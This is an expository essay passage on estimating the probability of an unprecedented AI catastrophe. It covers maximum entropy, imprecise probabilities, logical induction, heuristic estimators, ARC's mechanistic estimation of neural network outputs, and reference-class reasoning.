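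Jaynes accepts that the die may behave differently. If the tosses keep departing from the prediction, he says, we left out something that constrains the die, and the error is a clue to what it is. By 1900, physicists using what was in effect maximum entropy were predicting the wrong heat capacities for real materials. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, a central idea of quantum theory. This is a good defence of maximum entropy as a research tool, but less reassuring when the first sign of an error could be a catastrophe.

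John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered an argument from consistency in 1980. They listed conditions that any reasonable rule for choosing a distribution should meet, and aimed to prove that only one rule meets them all:

- The rule gives a single answer.
- The answer stays the same if we describe the problem in different coordinates.
- If we have information about two separate systems, such as a die and a coin, it makes no difference whether we treat them separately or together.
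- If we have information about some of the outcomes, such as the even numbers on a die, it makes no difference whether we treat them on their own or as part of the whole.

Their rule starts from an earlier estimate and changes it as little as the new information allows. Maximum entropy is the special case in which the earlier estimate gives every outcome the same probability. Johnson and Shore (1983) acknowledged in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"* that the conditions in the proof are not sufficient for problems with separate outcomes, like the die. They added the condition that the estimate should not change if the new information already agrees with it.

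The added condition is hard to object to. The condition about separate systems is more questionable, because it amounts to treating two systems as independent whenever we have no information about a connection between them. Someone who doubts the presumption of independence has little reason to accept that condition.

Jon Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, defends the rule as a way to avoid unnecessary losses. For example, suppose a forecaster publishes a probability for each number on the die, then pays a penalty of log₂(1/p) dollars, where p is the probability they gave to the number that comes up. The maximum entropy forecast has an expected penalty of $2.33 under every distribution with an average of 4.5. Any other forecast has a higher expected penalty under at least one of those distributions, so maximum entropy gives the lowest worst-case expected penalty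 when the forecaster doesn't know which distribution is right. A different penalty could favour a different forecast, and the losses from a wrong estimate of an AI catastrophe may be very different from the penalty in this example.

### The answer depends on how we divide the outcomes

If we know only the list of possible outcomes, maximum entropy gives each one the same probability. This is the much older principle of indifference, under which we treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them.

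We can often write the list in several ways, and the probabilities change with the list even when our knowledge doesn't. Suppose an analyst wants the probability of an AI catastrophe by some date and lists two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Each gets a probability of 1/2. If the analyst divides "no catastrophe" into nine outcomes, catastrophe gets 1/10. If the analyst instead divides catastrophe into nine kinds and leaves "no catastrophe" whole, catastrophe gets a total of 9/10.

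Partial knowledge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In an example from Williamson, an experiment has four possible outcomes, and the first has a known probability of 0.1. Splitting the remaining 0.9 equally gives each of the others 0.3. But if we had listed the last two as a single outcome, the second would get 0.45.

Quantities on a continuous scale have no natural list of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions an example from climate science. The time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls, so spreading probability evenly over one means spreading it unevenly over the other.

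Spreading probability evenly over a range can give very different answers depending on how the quantity is expressed. Suppose an analyst knows only that a certain kind of AI accident happens on average once every 10 to 1,000 years. Spreading probability evenly over the average wait gives a 9% chance that it is less than 100 years, because that covers 90 of the 990 years. But the analyst could express the same information as an annual rate between 0.001 and 0.1. Spreading probability evenly over the rate gives a 91% chance that the average wait is less than 100 years (0.09 / 0.099).

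Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, examine a famous version of this problem: how likely is a random chord of a circle to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how we pick the chord. They find that maximum entropy handles the puzzle no better than the principle of indifference, and that it creates a new paradox.

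Jaynes recognized this ambiguity for continuous quantities and tried to resolve it with symmetry. He argued that two problems with the same prior information should get the same prior probabilities. Suppose one person measures the average wait in years and another in months, and neither knows anything that depends on the unit. Their distributions should then have the same form, which requires spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the wait. Waits of 10 to 100 years and of 100 to 1,000 years then have a probability of 1/2 each, and working with rates gives the same answer.

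Symmetry also explains why 1/6 is a reasonable probability for each face of an ordinary die, since renumbering the faces would leave the problem unchanged. But swapping "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would change the problem, so symmetry does not support giving each a probability of 1/2.

Williamson's reply instead starts from the basic possibilities that our language can express. He argues that languages contain implicit evidence about the world because they evolve to describe it efficiently. That is plausible for words such as "red" or "heavy". However, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Ordinary language doesn't tell us whether to sort the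 possibilities into toothpaste and everything else, or into thousands of household objects and sea creatures. The categories of AI catastrophe have the same problem, because people had to invent them without having seen any examples.

### Keeping every distribution that fits

Even when the division is clear, a single number may not show how little evidence supports it. The die problem, as Jaynes stated it, has the same answer whether the average of 4.5 comes from a million tosses or two. But two tosses of a fair die average 4.5 one time in nine, so after two tosses most people would still think the die was fair.

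The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses. The other has never been tossed and may be biased. Someone who has to give a single probability of heads will probably say 1/2 for both, although they have much better evidence about the first.

The alternative is a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that an agent treats as compatible with the evidence. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. These are both close to 1/2 for the coin with the long record, and are 0 and 1 for the other coin.

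For example, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in 1961 that contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set has one distribution for each possible number of blue marbles, from 0 to 60. The probability of drawing blue therefore ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. But the probability of drawing either blue or yellow is exactly 2/3, because the blue and yellow marbles add up to 60 in every distribution. Recording only the separate ranges for blue and yellow would lose this information.

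The statistician Peter Walley extended the idea from events to bets with any pattern of payments. In his theory, the lower prevision of a bet is the highest price at which someone is sure they would buy it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which they are sure they would sell it. Suppose a ticket pays $30 if the marble is blue, $60 if it is yellow and nothing if it is red. The ticket is worth $20 on average if all 60 unknown marbles are blue and $40 if they are all yellow, so its lower prevision is $20 and its upper prevision is $40. Someone with a single distribution would have one fair price, at which they would both buy and sell.

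For Jaynes's die, the credal set contains every distribution with an average of 4.5. The probability of a six could be anything from 0, if the die lands only on 4 and 5, to 0.7, if it lands only on 1 and 6. The maximum entropy distribution gives 0.347.

*Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks* (Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, 2008) fits both approaches into one framework. Each starts with premises about probabilities and asks what follows for some other statement. If we accept only what holds in every distribution that satisfies the premises, we get a range, which is 0.3 to 0.6 for Pollock's two propositions. This is a deduction, so adding premises can never overturn it. If we accept what holds in the most even of those distributions, we get 0.42. This is a defeasible inference, which means new premises can overturn it.

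Ranges can also preserve disagreement. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both think the events are independent. The first then gives both events happening a probability of 1/9 and the second 4/9, which average to 5/18. But the average probability of each event is 1/2, so independence would require the probability of both to be 1/4. Averaging the two distributions has created a dependence that neither expert believes in. A credal set can contain both opinions, although the philosopher Isaac Levi, a leading defender of credal sets, wanted such sets to include all weighted averages of the opinions too.

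### Ranges from incomplete records

Evidence sometimes rules out some possibilities but leaves more than one. Statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory for this situation. Suppose investigators study 100 computer break-ins and want to know how often an outsider used AI.

| What the records show | Break-ins |
|---|---|
| An outsider using AI | 40 |
| An outsider, but not whether they used AI | 30 |
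| An insider | 10 |
| Nothing useful | 20 |

For a break-in picked at random from the 100, the degree of belief that an outsider used AI is 0.4, the share of cases in which the records establish it. The plausibility is 0.9, the share in which the records do not rule it out (40 + 30 + 20 out of 100). Plausibility is always 1 minus the degree of belief in the opposite, which gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 here.

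Unlike a probability, the belief in a claim can be greater than the sum of the beliefs in the separate cases it covers. The belief that an outsider was responsible is 0.7, but the belief that it was an outsider who used AI is 0.4, and the belief that it was an outsider who did not is 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some credal set. Dempster's rule, which gave the implausible figure of 31% for two positive tests, is part of the same theory.

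Probability boxes are a similar tool for quantities such as financial losses. A box gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the quantity is at most a given value. Suppose the probability that a break-in costs at most $1 million is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the probability that it costs at most $10 million is between 0.9 and 0.95. The probability of a cost between those two amounts is then at least 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and at most 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. The probability of a cost above $10 million is between 0.05 and 0.1. Unless we know the largest possible loss, the box puts no upper limit on the average cost, because a break-in that costs more than $10 million could cost any amount above that.

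### Updating a range

When someone with a credal set learns that an event has happened, the standard method is to drop every distribution that gave the event zero probability and condition each of the others on the event.

For example, suppose the probability that a piece of software has a hidden fault is between 10% and 40%. A test flags 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones, so each flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 4. After one flag, the lower end rises from odds of 1:9 to 4:9, which is 31%, and the upper end rises from 2:3 to 8:3, which is 73%. The range is now a little wider, but more flags soon narrow it, provided that the tests' errors are independent.

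| Starting range | After one flag | After three flags | After six flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 31% to 73% | 88% to 98% | 99.8% to 99.96% |
| 1% to 99% | 4% to 99.7% | 39% to 99.98% | 98% to almost 100% |
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

### When learning something widens the range

A range can also widen greatly, which researchers call dilation. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin where you can't see it. The friend also knows whether a claim unrelated to the coin is true. You know nothing about the claim, so its probability x could be anything from 0 to 1. The friend tells you only that the two "match", meaning either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or the coin landed tails and the claim is false.

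The probability of heads and a true claim is x/2, and that of tails and a false claim is (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the probability of a match is 1/2 whatever x is. The probability of heads given a match is therefore:

(x/2) / (1/2) = x

Before your friend spoke, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2. Now it could be anything from 0 to 1. If your friend had said the two did not match, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

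The philosopher Roger White considers this a serious flaw. The friend's remark seems to reveal nothing about the coin, and you knew beforehand that your probability of heads would range from 0 to 1 whatever the friend said. White argues that you should therefore have had that range from the start, which is absurd for a fair coin.

Defenders reply that the remark is irrelevant only if x is exactly 1/2. If you were 90% sure of the claim, learning of a match should make you 90% sure of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the credal set to a committee whose members agree about the coin but disagree about the claim. Once they learn that the two match, they reasonably disagree about the coin as well. The two possible remarks also have different effects. After a match, every member considers heads as likely as the claim, and after a mismatch, as likely as the claim being false.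 The ranges for heads look the same only because they leave out this connection.

Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories of rational belief, so giving up credal sets would not necessarily avoid them.

These replies explain dilation well, but dilation still has a drawback. For someone with a single distribution, free information never makes decisions worse on average, and dilation weakens this guarantee. Dilation also shows that the width of a range does not reliably measure the amount of evidence, because the range for the coin was narrowest before you learned anything.

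### Ranges that never narrow

The last row of the software table shows a second problem, known as inertia. If the range starts at 0% to 100%, no number of flags will narrow it. This is true even if the range excludes exactly 0% and 100%, because every final probability between them can be reached from some starting probability. For example, someone who starts at about 1 in 400,000 ends at 1% after six flags.

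This did not worry Walley. He argued that a range from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance, and that we should not expect to learn much from it. A range almost as wide, like the one from 1% to 99% in the table, can lead to useful conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that the full range is ever a legitimate state of belief.

The limits are hard to choose because the evidence does not tell us which to use. With a lower limit of 1%, the lower end of the range is 39% after three flags. With a lower limit of 0.01%, it is only 0.6%. This matters most to people who adopted credal sets because they wanted their beliefs to reflect only the evidence. Vallinder raises this objection against them in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma, in which they either cannot learn from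 the evidence or avoid that problem by means that seem to conflict with their own principle.

Another remedy is to discard the distributions that predicted the evidence very badly. In the software example, a distribution that puts the chance of a fault at 100% gives six flags in a row a probability of 0.8^6, or about 26%. Suppose we drop every distribution that gave this result less than a hundredth of that probability. The remaining ones started with at least a 1% chance of a fault, so six flags narrow the range from 0% to 100% down to 98% to 100%. This works, but the threshold of a hundredth is a choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has yet worked out the approach in detail.

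### What a number adds and a range leaves out

Defenders of ranges think a single number adds information that nobody has. In the coin puzzle, someone who applies the principle of indifference to the unknown claim will set x at 1/2 and conclude that a match is no evidence about the coin. That conclusion holds only if x is exactly 1/2, and the only reason to choose 1/2 is that we know nothing about the claim.

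Defenders of single distributions can answer that a distribution contains more information than the one probability it gives for an event. Suppose someone considers every possible bias of an untested coin equally likely. Their probability of heads is 1/2, but one toss that lands heads raises it to 2/3. If the coin had already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, another head would only raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.505. The single distribution therefore reflects the difference in evidence, although someone still has to justify treating all the biases as equally likely.

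They also think that a range leaves out reasonable judgements about which values are more credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin with three tennis matches. In the first, you know that the players are equally good. In the second, you know nothing about them. In the third, you know that one player is much better, but not which one. If you had to give a single probability that the first server will win, it would be 1/2 for all three matches. A range separates the first match from the others, but it could easily be 0 to 1 for both the second and the third, even though you know that a close contest is unlikely in the third. Gärdenfors and Sahlin propose rating the reliability of each distribution in the set and ignoring those below some threshold.

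The three safeguards raise the same difficulty. If the three failure rates are right, the true probability is certain to lie within the range from 0 to 1 in 100. But an engineer may have good reasons to think a shared weakness is unlikely, and the range does not reflect them if she cannot express them as a probability.

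## How can a probability be estimated when it is too hard to compute?

The engineer with the three safeguards lacks information about the world. Sometimes we have the information but haven't had time to work out what it implies. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference in *Logical Induction* with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Even if we know which program it runs, we may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and thinking longer won't tell us how the coin landed. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, we don't need to observe anything else, but we will still be unsure of the output if we haven't done the calculation.

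Ordinary probability theory does not allow this second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. That is a mathematical truth, and in standard logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. So "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and someone who follows the rule must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

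In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule only after someone has proved the implication. Fitelson's narrower reading of the theory requires certainty only about simple logical truths, so it also allows uncertainty about complex ones. But neither proposal gives a probability to use before there is a proof. If nobody has calculated a distant digit of π, 10% seems the right probability for each possible value, and a good theory should explain why.

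### Counting twin primes

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) begins with the famous number theory problem of how many twin primes there are below some large number N. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

According to the prime number theorem, a number of about the size of N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 1/(ln N)², so the number of pairs would be about:

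N / (ln N)²

For N = 1 million, ln N is 13.8 and the formula gives about 5,240 pairs. Smaller numbers are prime more often, so adding up 1/(ln x)² for each number x is more accurate and gives about 6,250.

But x and x + 2 are related. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, whereas x and x + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, because if one is odd so is the other. This doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Two unrelated numbers both avoid it with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability 1/3. The estimate must therefore be multiplied by (1/3) / (4/9) = 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor for every prime p greater than 2:

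(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

| Divisors taken into account | Estimated pairs below 1 million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| 2 | 12,500 |
| 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| All primes | 8,250 |
| Actual number of pairs | 8,169 |

All the factors together come to about 1.32, and the final estimate is within 1% of the true value. Christiano and colleagues point out that without a proof, nobody can rule out a further relationship that would change the estimate completely.

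The corrected method predicts 1.6 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. If pairs were scattered at random with an average of 1.6, four or more would turn up about 7% of the time, so the difference is no reason to doubt the method.

The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But assuming independence again gives an estimate of about 6,250 such pairs below 1 million, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. That probability was calculated with an allowance for chance, but not for the discovery of a relationship that nobody had considered.

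The method applies to much more than prime numbers. For example, SHA-256 is a standard program that scrambles any input into 256 binary digits, and the method can estimate the probability that at least one input of 256 binary digits produces all zeros. There are 2^256 such inputs. If the output digits behave like independent coin tosses, each input has a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments without fixed rules.

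### A program that weighs arguments

They want to find fixed rules for estimation. They define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess. It doesn't have to find the arguments itself. It resembles a program that checks proofs, except that a proof checker outputs no result until it receives a complete proof or disproof. A heuristic estimator always outputs a number, which it revises as people supply more arguments.

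Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give the example of estimating the sum of 20 digits: the sixth digit after the decimal point of √101, of √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first digit turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all 20 digits are calculated, the estimate equals the true total of 78.

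The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is the constant itself.
- The estimate of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the separate estimates.
- Any proof that a quantity is at least zero can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
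- Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are still informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that quantities are related. According to the paper, no known estimator had all six properties.

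A simple but bad estimator accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two limits, and outputs the midpoint of the tightest limits anyone has proved. Let A and B be the results of two long, apparently unrelated calculations, each of which is either 0 or 1. The product AB is 1 only if both are 1, so a sensible estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But if we can prove only that AB is between 0 and 1, the midpoint is 1/2. The estimator gives 1/2 to each of the four possible combinations of A and B for the same reason, so its estimates add up to 2. They should add up to 1, because exactly one of the combinations must be true. For the three safeguards, whose joint failure rate is between 0 and 1 in 100, the midpoint would be 1 in 200, even though nothing about the safeguards supports that figure.

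Assuming independence at every step can also give the wrong probability. Christiano and colleagues describe a small logic circuit with three random inputs, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate signals is 1. Each signal has a 3/8 chance of being 1. If the signals were independent, the output would be 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two signals share an input. An estimator can correct for this by tracking how signals are related, but the best general version that Christiano and colleagues could design often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

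### Good arguments can make an estimate worse

No estimator can guarantee that every valid argument will bring its estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and we want their sum. With no information, the estimate is 0. Someone then proves that A is +1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, which happens in a quarter of cases, the true sum is −1 and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. The proof still helps on average, since it reduces the expected squared error from 3 to 2.

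The same thing happened with the twin prime estimate. Accounting for even numbers is valid, but it moved the estimate from 6,250 to 12,500, much further from the true figure of 8,169, and only later corrections brought it back. Someone who wanted to mislead could present only the arguments that push an estimate in one direction, and Christiano and colleagues expect that this would usually work.

### Errors that should not be predictable

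The 2024 paper proposes another requirement, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If a forecaster expects to raise her estimate tomorrow, she should raise it today. Similarly, before the estimator has received the calculation for √101, its estimate of what it will output afterwards should be 90, the same as its current estimate. In general, let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The property that the authors call iterated estimation is:

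G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

A related property, error orthogonality, requires the error to be uncorrelated with the estimator's outputs for other quantities when those outputs use only arguments in Π. If they were correlated, adding some multiple of another output would improve the estimate.

These properties are appealing but hard to use. A program could satisfy iterated estimation just by recognizing questions about its own later output and answering them with its current estimate. Both properties also concern the program's estimates of its own behaviour, so they give little of the guidance a designer needs about what it should output for simple quantities.

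The authors therefore tried a version that an outsider could check. It requires the errors to average zero over many similar problems, and to be uncorrelated with certain features that are easy to calculate. For example, suppose each problem is to estimate 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers that average zero. The estimate 3b is right on average, but its error is 2a, so anyone who knows a can predict the error.

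This version had problems in both cases studied. One was estimating the average product of several correlated quantities that follow bell curves. Even among estimators that are weighted sums of the features, finding one that meets the requirement exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Meeting the requirement approximately is easier under some assumptions.

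The other case was the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. If all the entries are positive, so is the permanent. An estimator fitted to three features met the requirement but sometimes gave negative estimates for such tables. A more natural estimator avoided this, but its errors were predictable from the features. The authors conclude that the approach is unlikely to succeed.

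### Betting on mathematics

Another way to handle uncertainty about mathematics is to learn from experience which kinds of claim turn out to be true. Garrabrant and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed a theory of this called logical induction.

"Logical Induction" describes a market with a share for every mathematical statement. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price acts as a probability. In the background, a program slowly proves theorems. Each day the market sets its prices and traders respond to them. A trader is any strategy that a computer can calculate in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The market is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

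Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for claims that some distant digit of π is a 7. A trader who sells one share in each claim receives 30 cents every time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. This can't continue forever in a logical inductor, so the price must approach 10 cents unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Similarly, if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep profiting by buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle.

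Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market. Each day, their program combines a growing collection of traders into one, then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. In the limit, the prices obey all the rules of probability, and a statement's price reaches $1 or $0 only if someone could prove or disprove it.

If some quick program keeps producing true theorems, the market also eventually prices each new one close to $1, perhaps long before it is proved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them.

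A logical inductor doesn't help much if we need a probability by a particular date. The definition only rules out traders making unlimited profits, so the prices can be badly wrong for any finite length of time. Even if someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor.

We can't calculate how long to wait either. Suppose a program could set a deadline for any statement, after which its price would stay above 99 cents if the statement were provable, and could set similar deadlines for every level closer to $1. We could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching through all possible proofs while checking its price against the deadlines. If it is provable, the search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price will settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. But Church's result, which Pollock used against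 the usual theory of rational belief, implies that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable, so no program can set these deadlines. The authors call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Logical induction also works differently from a heuristic estimator. According to the 2022 paper on independence, a logical inductor given the argument about twin primes would not adjust its probabilities in response until many such arguments had made good predictions.

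### Competing with random sampling

Most of the researchers who developed heuristic estimators worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to prevent AI systems from behaving catastrophically. In 2025 ARC reorganized its work around a more concrete goal, as its researcher Eric explained in *ARC progress update* (2025). It wants to estimate how often a neural network does something by analysing the network's structure, and to do so better than the usual method of running the network on randomly chosen inputs and counting.

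For example, suppose a network's output is catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each true for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10^18. Estimating this by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while a few million runs are enough to measure each condition separately. The arithmetic is the same as for the three safeguards, but here the independence would come from examining the network instead of from a default assumption.

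ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every type of network has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of how the particular network works, is at least as accurate (in average squared error) as random sampling with the same amount of computing. The explanation is for a program to use, and could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. The estimator must do well on average over many questions about the same network, so that the explanation can't simply be the answer to one question.

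The estimator must also be mechanistic, which Eric describes informally as reasoning from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible inputs, and the estimator's default is that half of them produce a 1. It then checks 100 inputs, and all produce a 1. Sampling would suggest that nearly all the others do too. A mechanistic estimator doesn't treat those 100 results as evidence about the other 900 inputs, so it keeps the default for them and estimates (100 + 450) / 1,000, or 55%.

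This looks like the same failure to learn from experience that counts against treating all arrangements as equally likely. ARC answers that if a network really does always produce a 1, there must be a reason, with a short explanation that the estimator can use. Suppose a circuit with 100 binary inputs produces a 1 in 49% of cases when a simple argument predicts 50%. Perhaps different parts of the circuit share inputs, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and their 1,024 possible settings produce slightly more 0s than 1s. The explanation can then list the ten inputs, and the estimator can check all 1,024 settings.

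These examples make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. Even if it is true, someone still has to find the explanation. ARC hopes that a program could build up the explanation as the network trains, using about as much compute as the training does.

### Wide random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The researchers chose the weights at random. Their task was to estimate each particular network's average output when its inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

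A single unit needs no sampling. If its total z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus shows that the average of "z or zero, whichever is larger" is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

For a whole network, the researchers use cumulant propagation. This method summarizes the distribution of the inputs with numbers called cumulants, then calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants measure how much units vary and how pairs of them vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, including relationships among three or more units. The method ignores nearly all cumulants above a chosen order, so it still uses a default like the presumption of independence, but only after correcting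 for the most important relationships.

If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n (n units in each layer), its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial to their total, but the experiments mostly used units that replace negative totals with zero.

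Tests of the method used networks of width 256, with the average of about 17 billion random samples as the true answer. With two hidden layers (those between the input and the output), the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four, they were about 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, because errors build up from layer to layer.

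Cumulant propagation had the greatest advantage for rare events. The researchers estimated how often a network's output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 random samples. An event with a probability of 1 in 570,000 fails to appear in that many samples 99% of the time, and if it appears once, the sampling estimate is 100 times too high. At that probability, cumulant propagation's typical error was less than 30% of the true value. It remained more accurate than every rival method until the probability fell to almost 1 in 57 million.

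All these comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has yet tuned it for real hardware. A more serious limitation is that the method assumes the weights are random. Training can create specific relationships among many units at once, which the method leaves out. ARC suggests that additional advice, updated at each step of training, could specify which of these relationships the estimator should track, but it has not yet shown that this works.

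### Small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how hard even small trained networks can be to analyze. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with billions in a large language model. ARC has spent the most time on networks that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Result of ARC's analysis |
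|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that competes with sampling |

For two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network compares the two numbers after multiplying each by a factor, and the factors depend on which of several regions the pair falls in. In most regions the network always answers correctly. In the other two regions, the factors should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes a mistake when the numbers are almost the same. A simple geometric calculation gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

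ARC could check these regions one at a time, but their number grows exponentially as the list gets longer. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers reduced the work with approximate symmetries. That was not enough for the 432-parameter network, so they looked for units whose function they could recognize. They found five of the 16 that track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest when one particular number is left out. This let them design a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

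But most of the other 11 units have many connections and no obvious function, and the researchers could not use what they had learned to estimate accurately how often the trained network is right. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling on this network by analysing its structure would be a major research breakthrough.

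## Which past events can an unprecedented AI failure be compared with?

Running a network on 10,000 random lists gives a good estimate of its accuracy because those lists are typical of the ones it will receive. No such sample exists for AI catastrophes, since none has happened. Forecasters therefore look for comparable past events and ask how often those ended badly.

### From a frequency to a single case

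Direct inference uses a frequency in a class of cases, called the reference class, to assign a probability to one member of it. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of his neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas and we know nothing else relevant, the probability that Flint has fleas is 5%. The reference class problem arises because Flint is also a dachshund, a small dog and perhaps a brown dog, and fleas may be more common in some of these classes than in others.

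The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 22-year-old applicant is to make a claim next year. In a typical year, 5% of all its drivers make a claim, but 12% of those under 25 do. Drivers under 25 are a subset of all drivers, so the insurer should use 12%. Pollock called this subset defeat, because the figure for the subset defeats the inference from the wider class.

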